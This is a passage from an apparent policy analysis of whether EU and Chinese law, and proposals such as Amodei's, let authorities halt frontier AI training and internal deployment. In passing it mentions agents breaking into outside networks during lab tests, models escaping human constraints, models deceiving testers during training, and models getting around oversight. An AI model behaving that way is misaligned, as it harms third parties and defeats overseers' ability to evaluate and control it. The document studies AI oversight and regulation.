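Under Article 17 of the 2026 measures, an ethics committee may suspend or terminate a project that it has approved. The EU's AI Act contains no express power to stop development of general-purpose models, but the Chinese power belongs to the company's own committee. A company without a suitable committee uses an outside service centre, which has the same power. The company must let its committee work independently, though it also provides the committee's staff, offices and money. Follow-up reviews normally take place at least once a year, or every six months for projects on the list. The slower training run in the earlier example took 104 days, so it could start and finish between two six-monthly reviews.

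The state becomes involved at the second review. According to 中国电子报, an electronics industry newspaper, state-owned enterprises under central government apply to the relevant ministry, and other companies apply to the local authorities. The Hangzhou company would therefore apply to Zhejiang province. The authority assembles a panel of experts and replies within 30 days, and the company's committee then makes the final decision "based on" the panel's opinion. The measures do not expressly make a negative opinion binding, but a committee that ignored one would take a considerable risk.

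For projects on the list, this comes close to a licence for training, because the company may not start without approval. The two reviews could take 60 days, six times as long as the faster run in the example. Geopolitechs calls the procedure quasi-administrative approval and likens it to the regulation of medicines. The comparison is fair for listed projects but overstates the oversight of other projects, where a company in effect approves its own research.

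The review also gives the authorities some notice. A company must register a listed project on a national platform within 30 days of approval and report on it every year. But the company's own committee first decides whether a project is on the list, so a company that reads the list narrowly may never tell the authorities about its model.

### If the company ignores the review

Starting a project without the required approval breaks the measures, but they contain no penalties. Article 32 of the 2026 version instead refers to other laws, including those on cybersecurity, data security and scientific progress. The most relevant to research is the *Law of the People's Republic of China on Scientific and Technological Progress* (2021, text from China Daily). Article 107 of that law prohibits research and development that endangers national security, public interests or human health, or that violates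 scientific ethics. The ban is broad and has no exception for unreleased work.

The sanctions are narrower. Under Article 112, the authorities order the company to rectify the violation. They must terminate the activity if the company has received public science funding or made illegal gains. In serious cases, they can also temporarily bar the company from publicly funded research and from applying for related permits. Article 113, which covers breaches of research management rules, allows them to terminate only publicly funded activities.

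Suppose the Hangzhou company pays for everything itself and skips the review. An official could reasonably order it to pause until it obtains approval, since that is the obvious way to rectify the breach. If the research itself endangered national security, the official could also argue that the only way to rectify a prohibited activity is to end it. But Article 112 mentions termination separately and reserves it for cases involving public money or illegal gains. That condition would have little purpose if every order to rectify could end a project. The text therefore provides a decent basis for a temporary halt but a much weaker one for a permanent halt.

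A company that has taken a state research grant is more exposed. The translation refers to an entity that has "obtained fiscal funds" and doesn't clearly require that the funds paid for the offending project. On a broad reading, a small grant to one of a company's laboratories could allow the authorities to terminate a privately funded training run in another. The company would contest that reading and could also cite Article 109, which provides for sanctions against anyone who abuses power to restrict or suppress research.

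### Network security and data security

The first amendments to China's 2016 Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). They added an article on AI that commits the state to supporting research and computing power, improving ethical norms and strengthening risk supervision. The article imposes no duties on developers and gives authorities no power to stop any activity. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes it as a legislative basis for later rules.

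The older parts of the law are more useful to an official. CSET's translation, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), defines a network as a system of computers and related equipment that collects, stores, transmits, exchanges and processes information. A training cluster easily fits this definition, so its owner is a "network operator" that must prevent intrusions, keep logs for at least six months and report security incidents. DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) is equally broad. It defines data as any record of information, and data handling includes using and processing it. Training a model is therefore data handling, and the finished weights are also data.

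The table sets out the main powers that could affect a training run or an internal agent.

| Provision | When it applies | What the authorities can require |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 57 | A security incident has happened | Measures to remove the danger and keep the harm from spreading |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 58 | A network poses fairly significant risks, or an incident has happened | A meeting with the company's head, then rectification |
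| Cybersecurity Law, Article 61 | The company has neglected its security duties | Rectification and fines of up to 10 million yuan |
| Data Security Law, Article 44 | Data handling carries fairly major risks | A meeting, then measures to remove the risks |
| Data Security Law, Article 45 | The company has neglected its duties to protect data and refuses to make corrections, or has caused serious consequences | Suspension of the operations concerned, or loss of licences |

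Article 57 would probably allow authorities to halt internal deployment after an accident. If the Hangzhou agent broke into a hospital's network during a test, switching it off would be an obvious way to keep the harm from spreading. Authorities would find it harder to use the article to stop the training of the agent's successor. The company could argue that disconnecting the cluster from the internet removes the danger, and the law's definition of cybersecurity covers the reliability of networks and the safety of data, not the capabilities of software running on them.

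The fines are small for a frontier developer. Ten million yuan is about $1.5 million, enough to run 100,000 chips for roughly seven hours at the $2 per chip per hour assumed earlier. The law lets the authorities suspend a business for some violations, such as failing to check users' identities, but Article 61 does not include that sanction. Managers may worry more about Article 66, which provides for up to 15 days' detention for intruding into other people's networks. But it is doubtful whether this applies when an AI agent intrudes against the company's wishes.

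The most direct power to halt training is in Article 45 of the Data Security Law. If inspectors find the Hangzhou company's weights on a server that half its staff can copy from, they can order the company to fix the problem and, if it refuses, to suspend "relevant operations". These seem to include training that uses or produces the poorly protected data. The European Commission has no equally clear power when a developer fails to secure its weights.

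However, that power depends on how the company handles data. A company that guards its weights well and uses lawful training data commits no breach by building a model that can disable a power grid. Article 28 requires research on new data technologies to benefit society and conform to ethics, but Article 45 does not penalise a breach of Article 28.

### National security review

National security review depends less on a breach. Article 24 of the Data Security Law provides for reviews of data handling that "affect or may affect national security", and makes the decisions final. China's National Security Law of 2015 also provides for reviews of key technologies and of other activities that may affect national security. An official who feared a model's abilities could argue that training it is such an activity. These provisions are the best statutory basis for halting a training run over what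 the model might do.

It is much less clear what an official could order after a review. Article 24 lists no measures and is not specific to AI. If the review found a serious threat, forbidding the company to process the data would be a natural outcome, and the word "final" suggests that the company could not appeal. In July 2021 the Cyberspace Administration of China opened a cybersecurity review of the ride-hailing company Didi and stopped it from registering new users while the review continued, although existing users could still order cars. The case shows that the state can interrupt a large technology company's business at once, but it is not a precedent for stopping research, because Didi was serving the public.

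Article 60 of the Cybersecurity Law also gives the authorities an emergency power. With the State Council's approval, they can temporarily restrict network communications in a particular region to protect national security or public order. This could cut an agent off from outside networks, but a training run inside one data centre could continue without an outside connection.

### Export controls

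On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the banned items would include core technologies of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve national defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. Other important models would be on the restricted list.

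Exporters have had to register certain overseas transfers since the day the export controls were proposed, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Public consultation closed on 15 November. The controls would cover deploying models overseas if they contain restricted technology, but not giving foreigners access through a website, app or programming interface. They would also exclude technology already in the public domain.

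None of these controls restricts training in China. The Hangzhou company could train its model and use it for years without registering anything, as long as the technology stayed in the country. The controls might encourage companies to keep a model in-house, because using it in China needs no export licence.

Export controls could affect a training run that crosses the border. If a company in Hangzhou moved a half-trained model to its own data centre in Malaysia to finish training, the transfer might count as an export. The ministry has promised simplified licensing for Chinese companies that run their own computing centres abroad, which suggests that some of these transfers would need a licence. Refusing a licence would keep the run out of Malaysia, but the company could still finish it in Hangzhou if it had the chips. The authorities would at least learn through registration that the model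 exists.

### What officials can achieve without an order

The clearest reported case of informal direction involving unreleased models also concerns foreign access. According to a July 2026 Reuters report, recounted by AsiaOne, the authorities had talked to companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about possible limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Trivium China, a research firm, attributes the talks to the commerce ministry and has discussed what they could mean for the release of model weights. The October proposal was milder in one respect, because it did not restrict access through apps and programming interfaces. It is not known whether the companies had argued for that.

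The talks are good evidence that officials discuss unreleased models with developers well before any formal rule exists, but not that officials have tried to stop training. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's, and that DeepSeek had delayed its next model after failing to train it on the Huawei chips. If that is correct, official encouragement disrupted a major training run, but the aim was to support a domestic chip maker, and nobody had told DeepSeek to stop training.

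The rest is inference, though some of it is strong. China's cybersecurity and data security laws both provide for meetings between officials and company managers, so officials could use an existing procedure to request a pause. A large developer would probably comply within days, because refusing could put the filing number for its next product at risk. That is perhaps faster than the European Commission could complete the first step of an evaluation.

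But officials would have to know about the training run and want to stop it. China is trying to catch up with the leading American developers, and AsiaOne reports that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos worried Beijing and prompted Chinese companies to seek their own versions, so an official might well see a very capable Chinese model as protection. Provincial governments may be even more reluctant to intervene if the developer is an important local employer.

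There appears to be no public record of a Chinese order halting a training run or a company's internal use of its own model. This is only weak evidence that authorities have never halted either, because they may make an informal request without publishing a decision. This lack of publicity is also a serious drawback of relying on informal direction as a safeguard, since outsiders cannot tell what danger would prompt a request or what a company would have to do before resuming.

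### Towards rules for the whole life cycle

Chinese policy is moving towards supervising AI development as well as services. Conventus Law lists the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, issued in September 2025, among recent Chinese AI and data measures. The framework treats loss of human control as a risk, but it is guidance for developers and users and does not itself let a regulator stop a project.

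A general AI law looked unlikely in October 2025, when Caixin Global (2025) described the AI article in the Cybersecurity Law as part of a shift away from a single comprehensive law, which had stalled. A year later the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, said it would speed up legislation. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) describes the planned law as basic and comprehensive, and notes that China still has no unified national law on AI. The legislature has included AI legislation in its 2025 and 2026 work plans, according to Legal 500, but has not published an official draft.

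ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) reports that Wang Ruomeng, an official at the agency, promised safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI at its press conference on 3 November 2026. Wang also said developers and operators should disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. If these standards become binding and apply from the start of training, they would close much of the gap left by the Interim Measures. Incident reports from inside laboratories would be especially useful, because the authorities now have few reliable ways to learn about unreleased models.

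Wang did not announce a power to halt training. Much of the announcement was about making compliance easier through transition periods, guidance for companies and regulatory sandboxes for different industries. Disclosure rules would help the authorities decide when to intervene, but the authorities would still need another legal basis to order a halt.

Qing Yuan (2026) used much stronger language that month in an essay on the challenges of global AI governance in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could lead to goals that conflict with human expectations and could even threaten human survival. Rules that apply only to public services would do little about these dangers.

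The essay's remedies are more conventional. A follow-up on the journal's website calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, with safety red lines and AI always under human control. It would also leave industry reasonable room to experiment. In a July commentary on the same website, after the intrusion into Hugging Face, Zhong Yan (2026) had urged the world's leading AI companies to develop AI prudently, but wrote that refusing to develop it was certainly not the answer. The commentary also criticised the EU's strict regulation as bad for innovation. Officials read an essay in Qiushi as a sign of the party's thinking, but it gives nobody a legal power, and neither text proposes stopping a particular kind of training.

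Legal scholars have gone further in their own drafts, the best known of which is the Model Artificial Intelligence Law, from a group led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Its first version, published in August 2023, covered research and development as well as the supply and use of AI, so it did not include the general exemption introduced in the Interim Measures a month earlier. It also proposed a "negative list" of higher-risk products and services that companies would need a permit to develop or supply. Products and services not on the list would require only filing.

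Under such a law, the authorities could refuse permission for a training run before it began, and a company that went ahead would be breaking the law even if it never released the model. Whether the Hangzhou company needed permission would depend on the list. An internal research agent might not be covered if the list named products by their use, such as medical diagnosis or driving, but it would more likely be covered if the list were based on computing power or dangerous capabilities. The draft has no official status, and the legislature may choose a much lighter approach to research.

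## Whether stop powers should extend to training and internal use

Neither EU nor Chinese law expressly lets an authority halt a training run because the model may become too dangerous. The EU would have to decide whether to create such a power. Chinese officials can probably get a company to stop anyway, so the question in China is largely whether to put that power into law, with conditions.

### The case for leaving the exemptions alone

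EU legislators exempted development partly out of respect for freedom of science. Forbidding a project because of what it might produce interferes with that freedom more than withdrawing a product does, and the power to do so may deter people from starting risky projects even if officials rarely use it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, accept that a badly drawn boundary could discourage useful experiments. They also point out that American drug companies must submit trial protocols to the regulator before testing begins. The comparison is limited because a drug trial puts particular patients at risk, while most training runs endanger nobody directly. Still, the freedom-of-science argument is much weaker for a company building its next product than for a university.

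Supporters of the exemptions can also argue that most harm comes from use. Fraud and bad medical advice reach people through products, where users and outside researchers can notice them. The United States has drawn a similar line. *Free to Build* describes a June 2026 order that gives the government a voluntary window to review releases but leaves companies in full control of what they build. Critics can reply that the most common harms are not necessarily the worst, and that the frontier models companies test in-house can do damage on a scale an ordinary chatbot can't.

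A stop power could limit the burden on universities and small firms by covering only models trained with more than 10^25 operations, the AI Act's threshold. Training such a model costs tens of millions of euros, so the power would not apply to nearly all academic work. The threshold would need regular revision, though. LawAI, an American institute that studies AI law, warns that more efficient algorithms and techniques such as distillation may make models below a compute threshold worth regulating, while obligations on older models above it may stop being useful.

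Judging an unfinished model is a more serious problem. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses pre-training loss, which measures how well a raw model predicts text. Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief scientist, can use it to forecast a model's strength after pre-training. But loss doesn't measure what a model later gains from reinforcement learning, so an official might pass a checkpoint in May that becomes very good at hacking in June, or stop one that would have turned out harmless. Tests of behaviour have a different weakness, which is that a model may deceive its testers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists a propensity to deceive developers, "including during training", among the challenges that frontier systems may pose.

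The company faces the same uncertainty when it decides whether to continue, so uncertainty alone is not a reason to leave the decision to the company. An inspector can also establish some grounds for a halt without predicting what the finished model will do, for example that half the staff can copy the weights or that an agent under test has unrestricted internet access.

The last argument against extending stop powers is that work would move elsewhere. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* raises the worry that if the United States paused and China did not, the danger would come from Chinese models. Officials in Beijing presumably hear the same argument about American models. The argument carries real weight against a long general pause, but much less against a two-week stop to secure a server. The risk for the EU is also smaller than it sounds, because most frontier training already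 happens abroad. A company would more likely withhold its unreleased models from staff in Dublin, in which case Europe would lose some research work and nobody would be safer. Mistral AI would find it much harder to avoid a European order.

### The case for acting before release

Companies generally use their most capable models internally before customers can, often with fewer restrictions. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions, which developers build to comply with any request and use for research. An in-house system may also be able to change the company's code or launch training runs, which no customer's chatbot can do. Kwon and Casper cite a 2025 statement by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI wrote about 90 percent of the company's code.

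According to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models. If the companies keep those models in-house, a law that starts at release will not cover the models that these employees distrust most.

Harm can also happen before release, as the break-ins during laboratory tests in 2026 showed. Helen Toner of the research centre CSET told Axios (*Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, 2026) that people inside a company could misuse an unreleased model, or that it could leak to adversaries. Taking a product off the market does not affect stolen copies of the weights or a successor that the model has already helped to build.

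Liability law has gaps, though defenders of the exemptions can point out that hacking and theft are already crimes and that victims can sue. Gianmarco Gori told Soares that under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control involuntarily. He said it is unclear whether that defense should be enough for AI, or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent the escape. Zhang Ying notes in her Huxiu article that Hugging Face chose to work with OpenAI instead of pursuing it. She doubts that people harmed through a hospital or a power grid could identify the cause.

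The defender's better answer is that these arguments support knowing more about internal work, but not necessarily a power to stop it. Toner prefers regular assessments, perhaps quarterly, of the most capable models inside each company. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI calls for mandatory incident reports, greater visibility into internal deployments and "well-defined government response capabilities". Somebody could accept the reports and visibility and still resist a stop power. But a regulator that learned of an agent attacking hospitals, and could only ask for another report, would be in an absurd position. It seems hard to accept that such emergencies are possible and still refuse regulators at least an emergency power to stop the work.

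### What Kwon and Casper found

Kwon and Casper, both at MIT, compared the texts of four frameworks from 2025:

- the EU's AI Act, together with its Code of Practice;
- California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53);
- New York's RAISE Act;
- the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the US Senate.

The paper examines whether each law covers internal deployment, whether the assessments it requires keep up as a model changes, and what the regulator can find out. The paper analyses legal texts, has no data on what companies do, and leaves out China. Its EU analysis relies heavily on Pistillo's argument that a company's own use of a model brings that model under the AI Act, so it doesn't independently confirm that argument.

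They found gaps in the scope of all four. The clearest is in the Senate bill, which requires developers to hand over code, training data and weights on request and prohibits deployment that does not comply. But it defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody, so the prohibition does not cover a system that stays in-house. The two state laws do cover internal use, but some of their duties depend on a company using a model "extensively", which neither law defines.

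Another gap is that assessments can quickly become outdated. Suppose a company assesses an internal system in January, then fine-tunes it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the system may be far more capable, yet each change was small and the company decides which are large enough to report. Even the quarterly summaries that California and New York require might not reveal much, since they need not include the underlying test data.

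The information gap matters most for halting training or internal use. To show that the law covers a system, a regulator may need to know the system's training compute and how the company uses it, but can often demand those facts only after showing that the law applies. New York partly solves this by requiring large developers to register before they develop a frontier model in the state and to renew every two years. The register identifies the companies but not their internal systems. In the EU, a company must submit the detailed Model Report only when it places a model on the market, so for a purely internal model the AI Office mainly sees a general description of the company's procedures and any serious incidents.

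Kwon and Casper do not recommend one solution. They set out several, with their costs.

| Remedy | What it would improve | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Base duties on what a system does, such as work the company relies on | A company could not escape by calling the work research | Regulators depend on what the company tells them |
| Set a mechanical limit, such as total compute spent running the model | Harder to evade | May miss dangerous systems or catch harmless ones |
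| Reassess after certain test results, new uses or incidents | Follows real changes in the system | Companies may train models to pass, and criteria go out of date |
| Require continuous logs and allow inspections | Suits systems that change daily | Costly, and needs expert inspectors |
| Require confidential reports that include test data | Lets officials check a company's claims | Needs secure facilities and skilled staff |

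To back these up, they suggest fines scaled to revenue, personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal systems, and a ban on outside release until the company's internal work complies. None of the three is an order to halt. The ban on release comes closest, and it would suit the EU quite well because the Commission's leverage is over the market. But the Act would need new wording, since the Commission cannot now properly restrict one model as a way to control another.

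They also argue that internal use of a comparable system should trigger the safety and security requirements that developers already follow for outside customers. That works well for protecting weights but less well for filters that block dangerous requests, because safety researchers sometimes need an unfiltered model to find out what it can do.

### What each reform would let an authority do

| Reform | Could it halt training? | Could it halt internal use? | Main weakness |
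|---|---|---|---|
| Commission guidance on internal use | No | Perhaps, as risk mitigation | Does not bind courts |
| Amendment to the AI Act above a compute threshold | Yes, if drafted fully | Yes | Hard to enforce abroad |
| Life-cycle duty in Chinese law | Only with a power to suspend | Only with a power to suspend | Officials may apply it selectively |
| SB 53 | No | No | Relies on reports and penalties |
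| Amodei's proposal | Yes | Yes | Needs an agency that can judge the risk |

Guidance would be the quickest option. The Commission could state that a model with systemic risk counts as placed on the market once staff in the Union use it for ordinary work, and explain when an internal process is "essential" to a product. It could add that mitigation may include a short pause in that use. Companies would then know what to expect, and a court could settle any disagreement. But guidance cannot create a power that the Act lacks, and it would not help with a model used only in California.

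An amendment to the EU AI Act could create the power to stop training and internal use, but changing only Articles 2(8) and 93 would not be enough. The legislators would also have to change the exclusion of research models in Article 3(63) and the definition of a provider, or place the duties on "developers" above a threshold. The FRONTIER bill in the US Congress is similar to the second option. *Congress moves at tech pace* summarises the bill as requiring transparency and incident reports from any developer that trains a model past 10^26 operations.

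A threshold of 10^25 operations gives authorities more time and covers more companies than one of 10^26. On the earlier example's cluster of 100,000 chips, a model passes the lower threshold in about three days but takes 29 days to reach the higher one. The example model, at 3.6 × 10^25 operations, would never reach the higher threshold.

An amended Article 93 could let the Commission suspend a training run or internal use for, say, 30 days while the company fixes a specified danger. The order would be subject to quick court review, and the company would face daily penalties if it disobeyed. A power this limited would address much of the concern about scientific freedom.

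Enforcement is relatively easy in China. The general law now in preparation could require developers to assess risks and register large runs from the start of training, even if they don't plan a public service. That would give officials notice, which the Interim Measures don't, and officials could plausibly treat a pause as the way to correct a breach. An express power to suspend would be clearer, but it should come with published criteria and a way to appeal. Officials can already press a company privately, and without these limits they might use the new law only when it suited them.

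California's SB 53 shows that a law can cover internal use without giving the state power to halt it. According to Kwon and Casper, the law requires large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Developers must also send the state confidential summaries every quarter and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law protects some employees as whistleblowers. None of these provisions lets the state stop a training run or switch off an internal system. The main sanction is a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is about the cost of running the cluster in the example for five hours.

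According to Huxiu, a law that Illinois passed in July 2026 goes a little further by naming development as a trigger and requiring annual outside audits, though its core disclosures still depend on deployment. Zhang expects lawmakers to create a category of "quasi-providers" with duties during training, such as isolating test networks and monitoring a model's written reasoning.

### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

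Amodei's plan goes furthest. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, asked that the government be able to stop or discourage companies from deploying models that could well cause a catastrophe. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would also cover work inside the company. Developers would have to assess risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model.

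The central clause of Amodei's proposal, quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, would let the government block releases and "internal frontier training/deployments" that present an unacceptable risk to the public. Amodei wants a defined administrative process so that officials cannot act arbitrarily or in secret. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, calls the proposal close to a licence to train. He also notes that OpenAI, in its November essay, asks for shared limits on capabilities but gives government no role.

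Amodei calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable". Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, wants one and thinks that making advanced AI safe will take many years. He supports the blocking power anyway, because he trusts companies even less to weigh their own risks. But he thinks the current science of risk assessment makes contested judgement calls unavoidable, and he would prefer to cap the compute companies use for AI research.

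A separate clause would avoid some of those judgements by barring a company, for perhaps 60 to 90 days, from using a significantly more capable model to improve its future models. This would halt one kind of internal use automatically, before any official had found a danger. The hypothetical European procedure described earlier took 64 days to reach a request for mitigation, so a 90-day wait would be long enough, but a 60-day wait would end four days too early.

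David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, calls the whole plan "regulatory capture", meaning an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. VandeHei and Allen quote his reason: "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He adds that such rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses build. VandeHei and Allen reply that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially ones that people can download and modify.

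Sacks is right that audits and resident evaluators cost a small company proportionally more. His objection is weaker against a stop power limited to frontier training, because few small companies train frontier models. A business that adapts a large open model could still need protection, but the EU's one-third compute threshold for firms that modify someone else's model already largely provides it. A blocking power would also apply to Anthropic itself, which would be unusual for an attempt at regulatory capture.

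A stronger version of the objection is that an established company can live on sales of its current model while officials examine the next one, whereas a challenger with no product may run out of money. A company near the front also gains if the government freezes everyone roughly where they are. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei first called for a slowdown. But Karpf's worry is about letting the industry police itself, which is a reason to give stop powers to a public authority and not to let Anthropic write the criteria.

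Giving that authority enough capacity would be difficult. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews an earlier OpenAI proposal in which the outside evaluator could not block deployment, and finds that most of what even that system would need to work does not yet exist. A power to stop training would require more from the same missing institutions. To work well for American developers, the power would also have to be held by an American authority.

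### Disagreements of fact and of value

Some of this dispute is about facts that people could establish:

- *How much harm happens before release.* The evidence so far comes from incidents that companies disclosed or outsiders discovered, so it probably misses some. Mandatory reporting of near misses would give a better count.
- *Whether officials can judge an unfinished model.* Developers could compare tests of old checkpoints with what the finished models turned out to do. Kaplan's publication of Anthropic's loss curve, after OpenAI published its own, is a start.
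- *How far internal use speeds up AI development.* Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, find empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but its effect on capabilities is less clear.
- *Whether work would move.* If the Commission issued firm guidance, it could check whether companies withdrew internal tools from their European staff.

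Another factual question is what a halt would achieve. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pre-training, with other research continuing, will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He expects a 60-to-90-day waiting period, applied to every improved model, to postpone full automation of AI research by about two months. These figures come from his group's own forecasting model and are very uncertain, but they suggest that stopping a single run is a good way to fix a particular danger but a poor way to slow the whole field. Amodei, by contrast, calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, because a delay can erase one company's lead while barely changing when somebody reaches a given capability.

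Better evidence would not resolve every disagreement about stop powers. Leaving 100,000 chips idle for two weeks costs about $67 million at the rate assumed earlier. If the halt would certainly prevent an accident costing $10 billion, the expected savings exceed that cost whenever the chance of the accident is above roughly 0.7 percent. This ignores the commercial cost of falling behind, which could be much larger. Among people who accept these numbers, some might still argue that outsiders never agreed to bear even a 1 percent risk for a company's benefit, while others might argue that the state should not stop lawful research that will probably harm nobody, regardless of the calculation.

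People may also disagree about whether officials' or companies' mistakes are the greater risk. An official who stops too much can hold back a useful medicine and may favour a national champion, while a company that stops too little leaves others to bear the damage. Those who fear governments more will want a narrow emergency power with a short time limit, and those who fear companies more will want developers to prove that a run is safe before starting it.
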